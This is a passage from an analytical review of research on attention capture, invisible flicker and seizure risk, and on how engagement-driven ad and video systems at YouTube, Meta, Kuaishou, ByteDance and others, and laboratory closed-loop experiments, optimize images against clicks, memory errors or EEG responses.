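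Charles Folk, Roger Remington and colleagues had argued the opposite in 1992, that a stimulus captures attention only if it shares a property that the person is looking for. When people searched for a red target, a red cue in the wrong place drew their attention, but a white cue that appeared suddenly did not. This could also explain the red square, because people searching for an odd shape may be looking for anything odd, including an odd colour.

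The disagreement lasted over 25 years partly because response times are ambiguous. If a distractor causes no measurable delay, it may have failed to capture attention, or it may have captured it too briefly for the delay to be detected. Researchers also had no independent way to check what a person was set to look for.

Eye movements and brain recordings gave clearer evidence. Nicholas Gaspelin and Steven Luck had people search for a specific shape, such as a circle, among various shapes. Their first eye movement was less likely to land on a uniquely coloured distractor than on an ordinary one. Even the fastest eye movements, made after about 175 milliseconds, showed no sign of an initial pull towards the unique colour. When people instead searched for whichever shape differed from the rest, their eyes went to the uniquely coloured distractor more often than to other distractors. Gaspelin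 and Luck concluded that a salient item always produces a signal to attend, but that the brain can suppress it before attention moves.

This suppression builds up over several trials with the same colour, rather than working like a decision to ignore it. Telling people before each trial which colour to ignore can backfire and make that colour capture attention.

The main researchers on all sides then wrote a joint review, *Progress Toward Resolving the Attentional Capture Debate* (Luck, Gaspelin and colleagues, 2021). They agreed that some stimuli, including sudden onsets and unique colours, automatically generate a priority signal, which captures attention if the person isn't looking for anything in particular. They also agreed that a suitable mental set can prevent a salient item from capturing attention. Folk and Remington's original theory conflicted with the first point and Theeuwes's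 with the second.

The review did not settle how strong a distractor people can suppress. Theeuwes and a colleague had found that people suppressed an odd colour among four items but not among six or ten, where it stood out more. Gaspelin and Luck had found that people suppressed it among six. Nearly all of this evidence is about colour, and Luck and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether people can suppress a sudden onset, which may be a stronger distractor. Folk and Remington had found that onsets captured attention when they were rare but not when they were frequent. They attributed this to brain mechanisms that respond to novelty and adapt quickly.

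The debate continued after the agreement. Gaspelin and Luck's reply to critics, *Progress and Remaining Issues* (2021), addressed sixteen commentaries. In one of them, *The attentional capture debate* (2021), Lamy said the review glossed over important differences between the theories. In *The Attentional Capture Debate* (2023), Theeuwes proposed that people in the suppression experiments focused on a small area at a time because their targets were hard to find, and ignored whatever lay outside it without suppressing anything.

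The strongest evidence against that proposal comes from sudden onsets. In *Shattering the Attentional Window*, Lien and Ruthruff (2023) point out that onsets capture attention even in difficult searches, when the area of focus should be small, and that odd colours can fail to capture it in easy ones. They argue that capture depends on whether people are looking for anything unusual or for something specific. Woodman still lists capture among the field's continuing debates.

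The theories differ least about someone scrolling through a feed. People in these experiments resist distraction because they have a target, and most have had practice with the distractor. Someone scrolling with no particular aim may have neither. In a brain-imaging study that Luck and colleagues describe, a salient distractor captured attention only when prefrontal cortex activity had been low just before the trial, which they take as a sign of a weak or absent attentional set. The points on which the theories agree therefore imply that an onset in a feed will usually draw a first glance, at least while such onsets are rare.

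### Flicker too fast to see

All of these stimuli are visible, so viewers can notice them and object. In 2009, Bauer, Cheadle and colleagues reported in *50 Hz flicker triggers attentional selection without awareness* that a flicker viewers could not notice still drew their attention. Their 20 observers watched three striped patches. One patch flickered 50 times a second for about a second, and then the stripes in one of the three became slightly finer or coarser. People found the change 23 milliseconds faster when it was in the flickering patch. When asked which patch was flickering, they were right 34 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

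Flicker at 30 times a second had no reliable effect, even though people could see it slightly better. Groups of neurons that process an attended object tend to fire together 40 to 70 times a second, and Bauer and colleagues suggested that flicker in this range might impose the same rhythm. The advantage took about 300 milliseconds to build up and disappeared within 250 milliseconds after the flicker ended.

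In another test, observers learned that the change would usually occur on the side opposite the flicker, so attending to the flicker was a disadvantage. When the flicker was visible, at 25 times a second, they used this information and responded much faster on the opposite side (405 milliseconds) than on the flicker's side (559 milliseconds). At 50 times a second, they responded more slowly on the opposite side, as if the flicker had drawn their attention without their knowledge.

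When Van Diepen and colleagues copied the display, the patch seemed to flash at the exact moment the flicker stopped and the stripes changed. A high-speed camera showed no flash on the screen, so the visual system must have produced it. Observers could also locate the flickering patch 54 per cent of the time, above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The flicker gave an advantage of 21 milliseconds when it stopped as the target appeared, but only 2 milliseconds when it continued, which was not statistically reliable. Van Diepen and colleagues concluded that people had largely been confusing the illusory flash with the subtle change they were looking for.

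Flicker at 70 times a second, which people could not see, still gave an advantage of 11 milliseconds without any flash. Van Diepen and colleagues doubted that attention was responsible, because response times differed by a similar amount when there was only one patch and nothing to choose between. Mateescu and Bajić describe a later study in which members of the original group removed the flash and measured an advantage of 15 milliseconds.

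The most careful test was *No attentional capture from invisible flicker* (Alais, Locke and colleagues, 2016). It used a projector that showed 480 frames a second, which made the flicker much smoother than on the older monitors. A small disc flickered for 58 milliseconds at one of five locations, and then 18 people searched for an upright or horizontal patch among tilted ones. The disc marked the target's location on only a fifth of trials, so people gained nothing by following it. In Bauer's experiment, the cue was right half the time with three locations, so it was worth following.

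Visible flicker, at 20 to 48 times a second, had a very large effect. People found the target 358 milliseconds faster when the flickering disc had marked its location. At 60 times a second and above, they could not see the flicker, and it had no significant effect even when it lasted a full second. At 53 times a second, they saw the flicker only some of the time, and it helped only on trials when they located it correctly.

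These results rule out a large effect of invisible flicker, but perhaps not a tiny one. Searches took well over a second on average, so the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of 10 or 15 milliseconds. In any case, most online video couldn't carry such flicker. A video at 60 frames a second can alternate between two pictures at most 30 times a second, which is slow enough to see.

### Steering gaze with brief changes

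Designers can make a visible change hard to notice by removing it before the viewer looks directly at it. In 2009 Reynold Bailey and colleagues published a technique called subtle gaze direction. A small patch in the viewer's peripheral vision brightens and darkens about ten times a second while an eye tracker follows the viewer's gaze. When the eyes start to move towards the patch, the software stops changing it, so the viewer sees only an ordinary part of the picture. The method works because peripheral vision is good at detecting change but poor at detail. The system is a very fast closed loop, in which each eye movement determines what the screen shows next.

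Attempts to steer gaze with changes that people can't see have had less success. Mateescu and Bajić describe an experiment in which one of two outer discs appeared 16 milliseconds before the others. People couldn't tell which had come first, but they responded 11 milliseconds faster to a dot inside it. That experiment used plain shapes and measured button presses. In their own experiment, Mateescu and Bajić made parts of natural photographs flicker 50 times a second and tracked people's eyes. The flicker seemed, if anything, to repel people's gaze, but the researchers had not yet tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

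### Overlap with flicker that provokes seizures

Flicker draws attention at many of the same rates that provoke seizures. Every visible rate that Alais and colleagues tested drew attention strongly. The slowest, 20 flashes a second, is at the peak of photosensitivity, and many patients also respond to the faster ones. The contrast was also high, with the disc's brightness varying over 80 per cent of the projector's range, from roughly 15 to 137 candelas per square metre.

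The disc and the flashes in the *Pokémon* episode differ most clearly in size. The disc was 2.8 degrees wide on a screen of 43 by 24 degrees, so it covered about 0.6 per cent of the picture, whereas the flashes filled large areas of the screen. A patch can be small and still draw attention because it differs from its surroundings, but larger flashes are more likely to trigger seizures. A flash that fills the whole screen cannot guide the eye to one part of it, although it could still draw attention to the screen from elsewhere in a room.

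They also differ in duration. At 20 flashes a second, a cue lasting 58 milliseconds contains little more than one flash, while the usual danger to photosensitive people comes from a series of flashes. But attention capture could make a longer flicker more dangerous. The disc appeared 7.3 degrees from the centre of the screen. If it had kept flickering and people had turned to look at it, the flicker would have moved into their central vision, where flashes are more likely to provoke a seizure.

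Drawing a first glance is also very different from keeping someone watching. The capture experiments measure where attention goes within about a second, and their results suggest that onsets stop capturing attention when they are frequent. Flicker at about 15 times a second is also uncomfortable for many people. In *40 Hz audiovisual stimulation improves sustained attention and related brain oscillations* (2026), light and sound pulsing 40 times a second made people faster and more accurate in a vigilance task than constant light did. This is the closest evidence that flicker can help sustain attention, but the participants had been given a task, and the study did not test whether flicker makes people want to keep watching a video.

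Long sequences of flashes have therefore not been shown to help an optimizer scored on watch time. A brief flicker might help one scored on clicks, because viewers have to look at a thumbnail before they click on it. A single small flickering patch would probably pose little risk of seizures. But if twenty thumbnails on a page each contained a patch the size of the disc, the patches would cover about 12 per cent of the screen, and each would stand out less than it would alone. If the system then favoured larger or brighter patches, the page would get closer to the conditions that provoke seizures, particularly if the patches flashed in step. Nobody has tested whether a real system would do this.

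## How engagement-driven systems select and generate images

The laboratory experiments on attention measured fractions of a second, whereas companies that run feeds and sell advertising measure clicks, minutes watched and purchases. Some of their systems can only choose among existing images. Others edit an image until a model predicts that it will get more clicks, and the newest generate whole videos. Each step widens the range of images that a system can try.

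### Choosing among existing images

YouTube lets creators run a search of this kind themselves. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains that a creator can upload up to three thumbnails for one video, and that YouTube then shows all of them over the same period of up to two weeks. If one thumbnail clearly wins, YouTube shows it to every viewer from then on. Otherwise, it keeps the one the creator uploaded first.

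YouTube's thumbnail tests choose the thumbnail that brings the most watch time, which may not be the one that gets the most clicks. YouTube says this is because a good thumbnail helps people understand what a video is about, so they don't waste time on the wrong one. Many outside tools count only clicks and may pick a different winner. Scoring by watch time gives some protection against thumbnails that draw people to videos that disappoint them, but not against thumbnails that use a quirk of vision to draw people to videos they keep watching. Because the thumbnails are still images, these tests can't select for flicker.

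Differences between thumbnails are often small, and it takes many views to tell a small difference from luck. A common rule of thumb gives the number of views, n, that each of two versions needs:

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here p is the usual click rate and d is the difference the test should detect. A test of this size has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of d at the conventional 5 per cent significance level. For the plain and flickering thumbnails in the earlier example, with click rates of 5.0 and 5.3 per cent, p is 0.05 and d is 0.003, so the rule gives 0.76 divided by 0.000009, or about 84,000 views per version. Detecting a difference of a full percentage point would take only 7,600 views per version, while a tenth of a point would take 760,000. Most small channels will never detect differences this small, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users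 can.

An optimizer doesn't need this much certainty. If it shows each version 10,000 times and keeps whichever gets more clicks, it will keep the better one about 83 per cent of the time. Despite the errors, its choices over thousands of videos will still favour whatever raises clicks. A system can also pool results from many tests. If flickering borders gained 0.3 percentage points on average, a model trained on those results could learn this even if no single test had enough views to show it.

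Testing many versions at once uses up views on weak ones. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handles this problem for the wording of advertisements. The system splits the first batch of views equally among the versions. After each batch, it calculates how likely each version is to be the best and divides the next batch in proportion to those probabilities. In the main experiment, people wrote 10 of the 50 versions, and a language model reworked those to produce the other 40. The six best versions all came from the language model, and the winner's engagement rate was 45.1 per cent higher than that of the best human-written version.

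A second model, trained on the results of earlier tests, had guided the rewriting. Lee and colleagues checked how well this model could have picked the winner by itself, and the version it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50. The model was more useful for making a shortlist. Its top 30 included five of the six versions that beat the best human-written one, whereas a random 30 would have included three or four. A model that predicts clicks badly can therefore still guide a search if real viewers make the final choice. The experiment tested words, but the same should hold for pictures.

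### Editing an image for a predicted click

A system that edits images can produce ones that nobody uploaded. *AdSEE* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used software to alter the faces in advertisements on QQ Browser, a mobile app from the Chinese company Tencent. The researchers collected 20,527 advertisements and trained a model to predict click rates from the picture, the text and the category. An image generator represented each face as a set of numbers, and the researchers found changes to these numbers that altered one trait at a time, such as the smile or the apparent age. A genetic algorithm then searched for the mix of changes with the highest predicted click rate by trying many mixes, keeping the best, recombining and varying them, and repeating the process.

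Faces did better in this analysis if they smiled, tilted slightly downwards and had feminine features. Jiang and colleagues also ran the edited advertisements on live traffic for five days in 2022, with people screening them for ethical problems. The average click rate rose, which confirms that the edits worked as a whole, but not that each trait mattered. A smile added by software gives the viewer no information about the product, so it comes close to a perceptual exploit. However, it works through people's interest in faces rather than a low-level sensitivity, such as sensitivity to flicker.

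*CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop that the online retailer JD.com has used to change the background of product images while leaving the product unchanged. A model that handles both text and images writes two descriptions of a possible background, and an image generator produces an image from each. A reward model, trained on pairs of pictures of the same product with different click rates, picks the image it predicts will have the higher click rate. The first model is then trained to write descriptions more like the one behind the chosen image.

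Chen and colleagues found that training for reward alone could produce unsuitable backgrounds. If a dynamic, sporty background raised clicks on running shoes, the model might put a similar one behind cosmetics. The researchers added a second training objective that ties the background to the product. This correction depended on their noticing the mismatch, which was easy to see.

Software can also tailor its edits to each viewer. The software in *What Would You Click?* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) predicts which moments of a video a particular user will like and edits the best frame into a thumbnail. It sets the strength of the editing according to the thumbnails the user has clicked before. Light editing emphasises the subject and blurs the background, while the heaviest editing can replace the background and add new elements. One of the two datasets behind this work uses EEG recordings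 to label the moments people found engaging, so brain signals have already served as training data for choosing thumbnails, at least in research.

In a test, 30 people each viewed thumbnails for 20 videos and clicked the one they found most appealing for each video. The new method received 63.3 per cent of first choices, and its best rival received 8.3 per cent. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because participants saw several of the method's thumbnails for each video, at different editing strengths, but only one from each of six rivals. If they saw all five strengths, random clicking would have given the method about 45 per cent of first choices. Each of its thumbnails would then have won about 13 per cent on average, which is still more than any rival, but by a much smaller margin.

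Some participants favoured nearly unedited frames and others favoured the strongest editing. After watching the videos, they rated heavily edited thumbnails about as faithful to the content as lightly edited ones, so the editing doesn't seem to have misled them. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real platform. A platform that used it could show the most heavily edited thumbnails to the people who respond to them most, without knowing why they respond.

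### Generating video with engagement as the reward

*NextAds* (2026) proposes a next step in which an advertising system would create and refine videos as it serves them, using viewers' responses, instead of choosing from a pool of finished videos. Each video would first have to pass checks for effectiveness, platform policy and privacy. By June 2026 the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou was already running a similar system. Its engineers Cheng, Wang and colleagues describe it in unusual detail in *Recommendation as Generation* (2026).

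Kuaishou's system gives every video two short codes. The content code represents what the video is about, and the creative code represents its style, rhythm and atmosphere. Each code is made up of four numbers, each with 8,192 possible values. A recommendation model takes a user's profile and past behaviour and predicts the codes of the videos that the user will respond to next. The system can then make a new video with those codes, whereas an ordinary system would look for existing ones.

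A language model turns the predicted codes and information about the advertised product into instructions for each shot, including the scene, camera movement and pace. Three software agents carry out the instructions. One plans the pictures, one adds speech and music, and one adds subtitles, transitions, visual effects and calls to action. They can revise the result at most twice. In one example, the system predicted from the profile of a woman aged 25 to 34 that she was interested in baby care and good value, and produced an advertisement to match.

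The agents take about three minutes per video, which is too long for someone waiting for the next item in a feed. The system therefore stores finished videos under their codes. When a user's predicted content code has no match in the store, the system shows the closest video it has and queues the missing one. As a result, the videos are personalised to an interest, which many users may share, rather than to one individual.

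Training raises the following reward for a video y:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{feedback}}(y) - \lambda_a \max(0,\ \tau_a - R_a(y)) - \lambda_q \max(0,\ \tau_q - R_q(y))$$

The user feedback term is the objective. It combines recorded clicks, likes, saves and purchases with predictions from the platform's existing ranking models, because recorded responses are sparse and arrive late. The other two terms, R_a and R_q, are constraints. R_a measures how well the video matches the predicted interest, and R_q measures its quality. Each has a minimum, τ, and a video that scores below it receives a penalty with weight λ. The training process adjusts these weights according to how far the videos fall short.

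In an invented example, the minimum for quality is 0.70 and the penalty weight is 5, so an advertisement's reward is its feedback score minus 5 times any shortfall in quality. A plain advertisement with a feedback score of 1.0 and a quality of 0.75 has a reward of 1.0. A showier one with a feedback score of 1.2 but a quality of 0.65 has a reward of 1.2 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.95, so the plain one wins. If the showier one's quality rose to 0.70, its reward would be 1.2 and it would win. Improving the plain one's quality would not help it, since quality above the minimum earns nothing. Once videos meet both minimums, only feedback distinguishes them.

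Cheng and colleagues set both minimums for the video agents fairly high, at 1.1 standard deviations above the model's average before this stage of training. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 14 per cent of the earlier videos would have met the quality minimum.

Whether a harmful effect would count against a video depends on what the quality score measures. The visual part of the score covers attractiveness, coherent motion and stable rendering, the audio part covers how well speech and music fit the pictures, and the effects part covers subtitles, highlights and interactive elements such as buttons. Cheng and colleagues mention no check for flashes or attention capture, though Kuaishou could check for these elsewhere, for instance when staff review advertisements. Scoring stable rendering might reduce flicker caused by a generator's mistakes, but it is less clear that it would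 discourage a flashing banner the effects agent had added on purpose.

Kuaishou has over 400 million daily users. Cheng and colleagues tested the system in its advertising by comparing revenue with and without each new part:

| System | Revenue gain over older recommender | Revenue gain over strong baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Existing generative recommender (the strong baseline) | 3.53% | |
| With the new codes | 4.46% | 0.90% |
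| With the new codes and generated video | 5.46% | 1.87% |

The full system earned 1.87 per cent more than the strong baseline. Nearly half of this gain came from the new codes, which improved the choice among existing videos before the system generated anything. Generating videos and training on the reward added roughly another 1 per cent. That is worth a lot of money at Kuaishou's size, but it is a small change in people's behaviour. The visual features that caused it can't be identified from the revenue figures. Separately, 20 judges compared the agents' videos with conventionally produced ones, preferring the agents' in 52.9 per cent of cases and the conventional ones in 34.4 per cent. The judges included engineers, product managers and advertising clients, so their taste may differ from that of ordinary viewers.

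### TikTok's version, and the gap between clicks and quality

ByteDance, TikTok's developer, has built a similar system for TikTok advertisements and has taken more care to measure viewers' responses fairly. In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain that a video's click rate normally depends on where and to whom the advertising system shows it, so they reserved some traffic for an experiment. The system made 12 videos for each product and showed them to viewers at random. Among the videos with at least 1,000 views, the researchers paired those with the highest and lowest click rates in each group, and within a month they had a million pairs for training.

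A thousand views is small by the rule above. If 12 videos all had a true click rate of 5 per cent and 1,000 views each, luck alone would typically separate the highest and lowest measured click rates by about 2 percentage points. Many of the pairs may therefore be weak evidence of which video was better. The reward model trained on them picked the more-clicked video in 60.85 per cent of new pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Bu and colleagues attribute the modest accuracy partly to the model's lack of information about individual users, and noisy pairs may be another reason.

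Because rewarding clicks can favor clickbait and videos with visible glitches, ByteDance also trained a model to judge quality. Advertising experts wrote the quality standards, and annotators compared pairs of videos. One of the standards' five aspects of quality is "attention grabbing strength", so a reward based on them could discourage clickbait while encouraging other ways of capturing attention.

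The quality model agreed with the annotators on 69.5 per cent of pairs, but its favourite was the more-clicked video in only 53.3 per cent. Noise in the click data must account for some of this gap. Even so, reviewers' idea of a good advertisement seems to have had little to do with what people clicked. Bu and colleagues then trained the video system with different rewards and compared its videos with those it had made before this training:

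| Reward used in training | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both (60% clicks, 40% quality) | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Training for either clicks or quality alone barely improved the other. Training for both did nearly as well on clicks as training for clicks alone. However, the same two models supplied the rewards and scored the results, so the percentages may partly reflect videos that exploit the models' mistakes.

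Among real viewers, the final system raised the click rate by 2.72 per cent compared with its earlier version, and the rate at which clicks led to purchases or other results by 2.63 per cent. These are relative gains, so a click rate of 5 per cent would rise to about 5.14 per cent. Detecting that rise would take about 410,000 views per version under the rule of thumb.

ByteDance's system has more human guidance than Kuaishou's. It chooses from more than a dozen strategies defined by advertising experts, such as replacing the music, adding stickers or rearranging clips. It can also order new footage from a video generator, so it can still produce a wide range of videos. A newer system at JD.com, described in *CutAgent* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is more restricted because it builds its videos from existing clips. Predicted clicks have a weight of 0.60 in its reward, but the model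 that predicts them receives a written plan of the advertisement and product information, not the finished pictures. That model could score a plan higher for opening with a striking shot, but it couldn't learn that one particular flash works better than another.

Some researchers are also trying to replace human viewers with simulated ones during training. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a recommender system with rewards from a simulated user, which was trained on records from a short-video platform. The system recommends items but doesn't make images.

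### Visual features in real feeds

These systems show that software can raise clicks by changing what people see, but their designers seldom report which visual changes were responsible. Exceptions include the faces in Tencent's advertisements and the timing of cuts. Bu and colleagues observed that videos tended to perform better when their cuts fell on the beat of the music. These cuts are slower than the flashes that provoke seizures. At 120 beats per minute, a cut on every beat gives two cuts a second, which would produce only one flash a second even if the shots alternated between bright and dark. Neither finding isolates the effect of brightness or motion, and neither concerns watch time.

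There is more direct evidence on changes in brightness from children's video. For a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, Shepherd (2026), in *Learning with Limited Attention*, sampled popular programmes for preschool children from three sources: YouTube Kids, which is free and carries advertising; paid services such as Netflix and Disney+; and the American public broadcaster PBS. Software compared the luminance, L, of each pixel in each frame with its luminance in the frame before. It added up the absolute changes over the whole picture and averaged them over the n frames of the video:

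$$\text{Mean flicker} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\ \sum_{\text{pixels}} \left|L_i - L_{i-1}\right|$$

Mean flicker was highest in the advertising-supported videos and lowest on PBS, and the differences remained after Shepherd controlled for publication year. Newer videos also had more flicker than older ones, whatever their source.

The series *Cocomelon* appears on both YouTube and Netflix. Its YouTube videos scored 54 per cent higher than its Netflix episodes (237,972 against 154,371), although both come from the same producer. The YouTube videos in the sample had nearly four billion views. A producer who earns more when children keep watching might well choose livelier pictures for the free version, but the two versions may also differ in other ways, such as episode length and format. Shepherd had no data on clicks or watch time, so the comparison doesn't establish that flicker attracted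 those views.

"Flicker" in this study is also much milder than the flashes in clinical tests. Shepherd reduced every frame to 256 by 256 pixels, so a score of 237,972 means that pixels changed by an average of 3.6 units from one frame to the next, compared with 2.4 units for Netflix. The scale runs from 0 to 255 if the software used its standard 8-bit format. Moving characters and frequent cuts could easily produce changes of this size.

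A video with low average flicker can also contain a dangerous moment. Suppose a ten-minute video at 25 frames a second contained ten full-screen flashes within one second, each a rise and fall of 200 units. The flashes would add less than 0.3 units to the video's average, but they could provoke a seizure in many photosensitive people. Mean flicker therefore can't be used to test for seizure risk, though it is a reasonable measure of how lively a video looks.

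In a separate experiment in the dissertation, young children learned the names of new toys from a screen. The toys appeared either on a plain grey background or in front of colourful videos of natural scenes, with the same spoken words. The children looked at the screen more when the background was moving, but they learned about as many names either way. Among those who saw the moving background, the children who looked most learned the fewest names.

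A system scored on looking time would choose the moving background, although it did nothing for learning. This is close to a perceptual exploit observed under controlled conditions. But the children may have enjoyed the scenery, and viewers also value enjoyment. Shepherd suggests that salient pictures overload young children and disrupt learning. That would fit the result for the most attentive children, but so would other explanations, such as that children looked longer because they found the names hard to learn.

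If livelier video does interfere with learning, children in low-income families may be more exposed to it. Shepherd cites a 2020 survey in which half of children up to age eight in low-income American families watched YouTube every day, compared with 29 per cent in high-income families.

### Optimization and imitation

The rise in flicker over the years could have several causes. YouTube's recommendation software might have favoured livelier videos, which would change what children see even if no producer changed their videos. Producers might have edited their videos in response to their own viewing figures. Shepherd cites reporting that makers of popular children's programmes use engagement data to reduce the moments when children look away. A producer who does this is running an optimizer in which people make the changes. Producers might instead have copied the look of successful channels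 without measuring anything. Cheaper animation tools could also have contributed.

YouTube's thumbnail test is an unlikely cause, because it isn't available for videos made for children and doesn't change the video itself. Data on the finished videos can't distinguish between the remaining explanations. A platform could test whether flicker increases watch time by showing randomly chosen viewers versions of one video that differed only in flicker and comparing how long they watched. The recommendation software and the producers could select for flicker only if it had this effect, but copying could continue without it.

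Imitation also differs from optimization once everyone has copied the same thing. In its advice on testing thumbnails, YouTube tells creators that "Orange can pop until everyone does orange, then purple might pop." Salience theory predicts the same effect. Creators who copy one another's colours may therefore keep changing them without making them stronger. With brightness and cutting speed, however, a creator can stand out from bright, fast-cut videos by making one that is even brighter and cut even faster.

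Newer systems combine the two processes. ByteDance's system can retrieve the best-performing advertisements, identify their narrative structure and adapt it to another product. It then trains on the clicks the new advertisement receives. Such a system could spread a trick that one advertiser discovered by luck much faster than people would by copying it by hand.

### No documented case of seizure-risk video

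None of these studies reports an engagement-driven system that produced video with a seizure risk. The known accidents with flashing images, including the *Pokémon* episode and the London Olympics film, involved programmes and advertisements made by people. It remains a conjecture that a system optimizing for clicks or watch time would produce dangerous flashes.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Bu and colleagues mention testing their videos for flashes, and a seizure would not show up in the click and revenue figures they collected. Harm would also be harder to notice than it was in 1997, when one broadcast sent hundreds of children to hospital in one evening. If a system made a video advertisement for a narrow interest and showed it to 20,000 people over several weeks, about five would have photosensitive epilepsy. Even if one had a seizure,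 the family and the doctor would have little reason to connect it with an advertisement that almost nobody else had seen.

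## Experiments that evolve images from people's live responses

Commercial systems learn mainly from the pooled clicks and purchases of many viewers. A few laboratories have built closed-loop systems that work with one person at a time and can use scores that no platform records, such as memory errors or brain activity. These experiments offer fairly direct evidence on whether a blind search can find images that affect people, but none of the main ones involved more than 16 participants.

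### How the loop works

These experiments use an image generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The program can search among codes because a small change to the code usually gives a slightly different picture of the same general kind, whereas changing pixels at random would soon produce static.

Most of the loops use a genetic algorithm like the one that edited Tencent's advertisements, but a person's responses supply the scores. For example, if each code had two numbers, the high-scoring parents (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.1) could produce the child (0.2, 0.1), which a random change might turn into (0.25, 0.08). The method needs no gradient, so it can work directly with a human viewer.

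Another option is a *surrogate*, a simple statistical model that the program fits to the scores it has collected so far. If f̂(z) is the score the surrogate predicts for code z, the program can move the code in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta \nabla \hat{f}(z)$$

Here η is the step size. A surrogate can make better use of each response, but it may predict responses poorly for pictures unlike those the person has already seen.

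With enough responses, such a search can produce an image that gets a stronger response than any photograph tested. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) took a method that neuroscientists had developed to find images that excite monkey neurons, and tested it on units in artificial neural networks. For a unit that had learned to recognise goldfish, the highest activation from more than 1.4 million photographs was 40.55. After testing 10,000 images, the search had produced one with an activation of 72.42. Unlike artificial units, people get tired and bored, and few would sit through 10,000 images.

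### Images that disrupt memory

In *Human-in-the-loop synthesis of behaviorally salient “super-distractors”*, Sen, Parashar and colleagues (2025) adapted XDream to search for pictures that disrupt working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Designing salient, naturalistic “super-stimuli” with deep generative models*, Mukherjee, Parashar and colleagues (2024) optimized pictures using predicted brain responses. The 2025 experiment instead scored pictures on people's actual behavior.

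Four pictures appeared for a quarter of a second, above, below, left and right of the centre of the screen. After a burst of visual noise, they reappeared one at a time, and the participant pressed an arrow key to show where each had been. Three were generated pictures that stayed the same for all participants. The fourth was the distractor, which the program evolved separately for each person.

For eight of the 16 participants, a distractor scored well if the person often misplaced the other three pictures. For the other eight, who were controls, the program reversed the scoring to favour distractors that appeared when people placed the other pictures correctly. Each person did 400 trials and saw four generations of ten distractors. If the distractors shared the trials equally, each score came from ten trials, or 30 answers about the other pictures. For someone who got 70 per cent of these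 right, luck alone would typically shift the score by about 8 percentage points, so the selection was rough.

Accuracy fell significantly from the first generation to the last in the experimental group (p = 0.003) but didn't change significantly in the control group (p = 0.574). Sen and colleagues conclude that the search produced increasingly disruptive images.

That may be right, but one significant change and one non-significant change don't show that the groups differed. Suppose accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points in the experimental group, with a standard error of 1, and by 1.8 points in the control group, with a standard error of 3. With eight people in each group, t-tests would give p-values close to the reported ones, but the difference between the groups would be 2.6 points with a standard error of about 3.2, which could easily be due to chance. If both standard errors were 1,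 similar p-values would imply a fairly convincing difference of about 3.8 points, with a standard error of 1.4. The reported p-values fit either case, and only a direct comparison of the changes could distinguish between them. Sen and colleagues report only one direct comparison of the groups, and it concerns the images. The distractors had not become significantly more alike in the experimental group than in the control group (p = 0.195).

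The reversed scoring also makes fatigue harder to rule out. Sen and colleagues argue that fatigue can't explain the experimental group's fall in accuracy, because the controls did the same task and their accuracy held steady. But the program was searching for pictures that would help the controls. If it found some, they could have offset a loss from fatigue, and fatigue might then explain part of the experimental group's fall. A third group with randomly chosen distractors would have given a clearer answer.

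All the distractors were pictures of ladybugs. Sen and colleagues had also tried cars and plates in pilot work but, judging by eye, the ladybug images converged better. Nobody yet knows whether the method works with pictures of other things.

It is also unclear how the distractors disrupted memory, because the score would reward either of two effects. A distractor could have drawn attention away from the other three pictures, which would be attention capture, or it could have looked so much like them that people mixed them up. Sen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that distractors resembling the targets interfere strongly.

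Sen and colleagues suggest that such images could be relevant to neuromarketing, the use of brain science in advertising. However, the experiment measured disrupted memory, which is very different from watch time. A thumbnail that makes people forget where its neighbours were might also attract more first glances, but the experiment didn't measure how long people looked at anything or whether they wanted to see more.

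### The brain's response to flicker

An optimizer can also use brain activity as its reward. When a light flickers ten times a second, the EEG over the visual cortex shows a rhythm at the same rate, often with further rhythms at multiples of it. This response is called a *steady-state visual evoked potential*. It is easy to distinguish from the rest of the EEG (Tsoneva, Garcia-Molina and Desain, 2023, *Electrophysiological model of human temporal contrast sensitivity based on SSVEP*), so engineers often use it in brain-computer interfaces. For example, if several buttons on a screen flicker at different rates, a computer can work out from the EEG which one a person is looking at.

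A response in the visual cortex need not affect what a person sees or does. Tsoneva and colleagues found evidence of the steady-state response even when people noticed no flicker, particularly at rates above 50 flashes a second. Alais and colleagues found that flicker at 60 or more flashes a second had no significant effect on attention.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *The VEP Booster*, built a loop to make the steady-state response larger and clearer, so that brain-computer interfaces could detect it more reliably. A generator made images, an EEG headset recorded the participant's response as each one flickered on a screen, and a genetic algorithm bred new images from those with the best responses. After eight rounds, the mean response of five people was 76.5 per cent higher than the response to natural images. The images had become more complex and higher in contrast, and high contrast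 is a risk factor for seizures.

The comparison images showed no similar rise over the rounds, which makes it more likely that the search was responsible. Luo and colleagues also showed images from the first and last rounds to a mouse with electrodes in its visual cortex. All the last-round images evoked strong responses, but only three first-round images evoked obvious ones.

The exact size of the gain is less certain. Luo and colleagues report a largest individual improvement of 105 per cent, but their results table includes amplitude gains of up to 132 per cent. The table's baseline is the first round, which they label "Nature Images" although the generator made those images. The 76.5 per cent gain may therefore be partly an improvement on the generator's own starting images. Luo, Jiang and colleagues presented the system under the same title at a neuroscience meeting in 2025, but no larger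 trial seems to have appeared.

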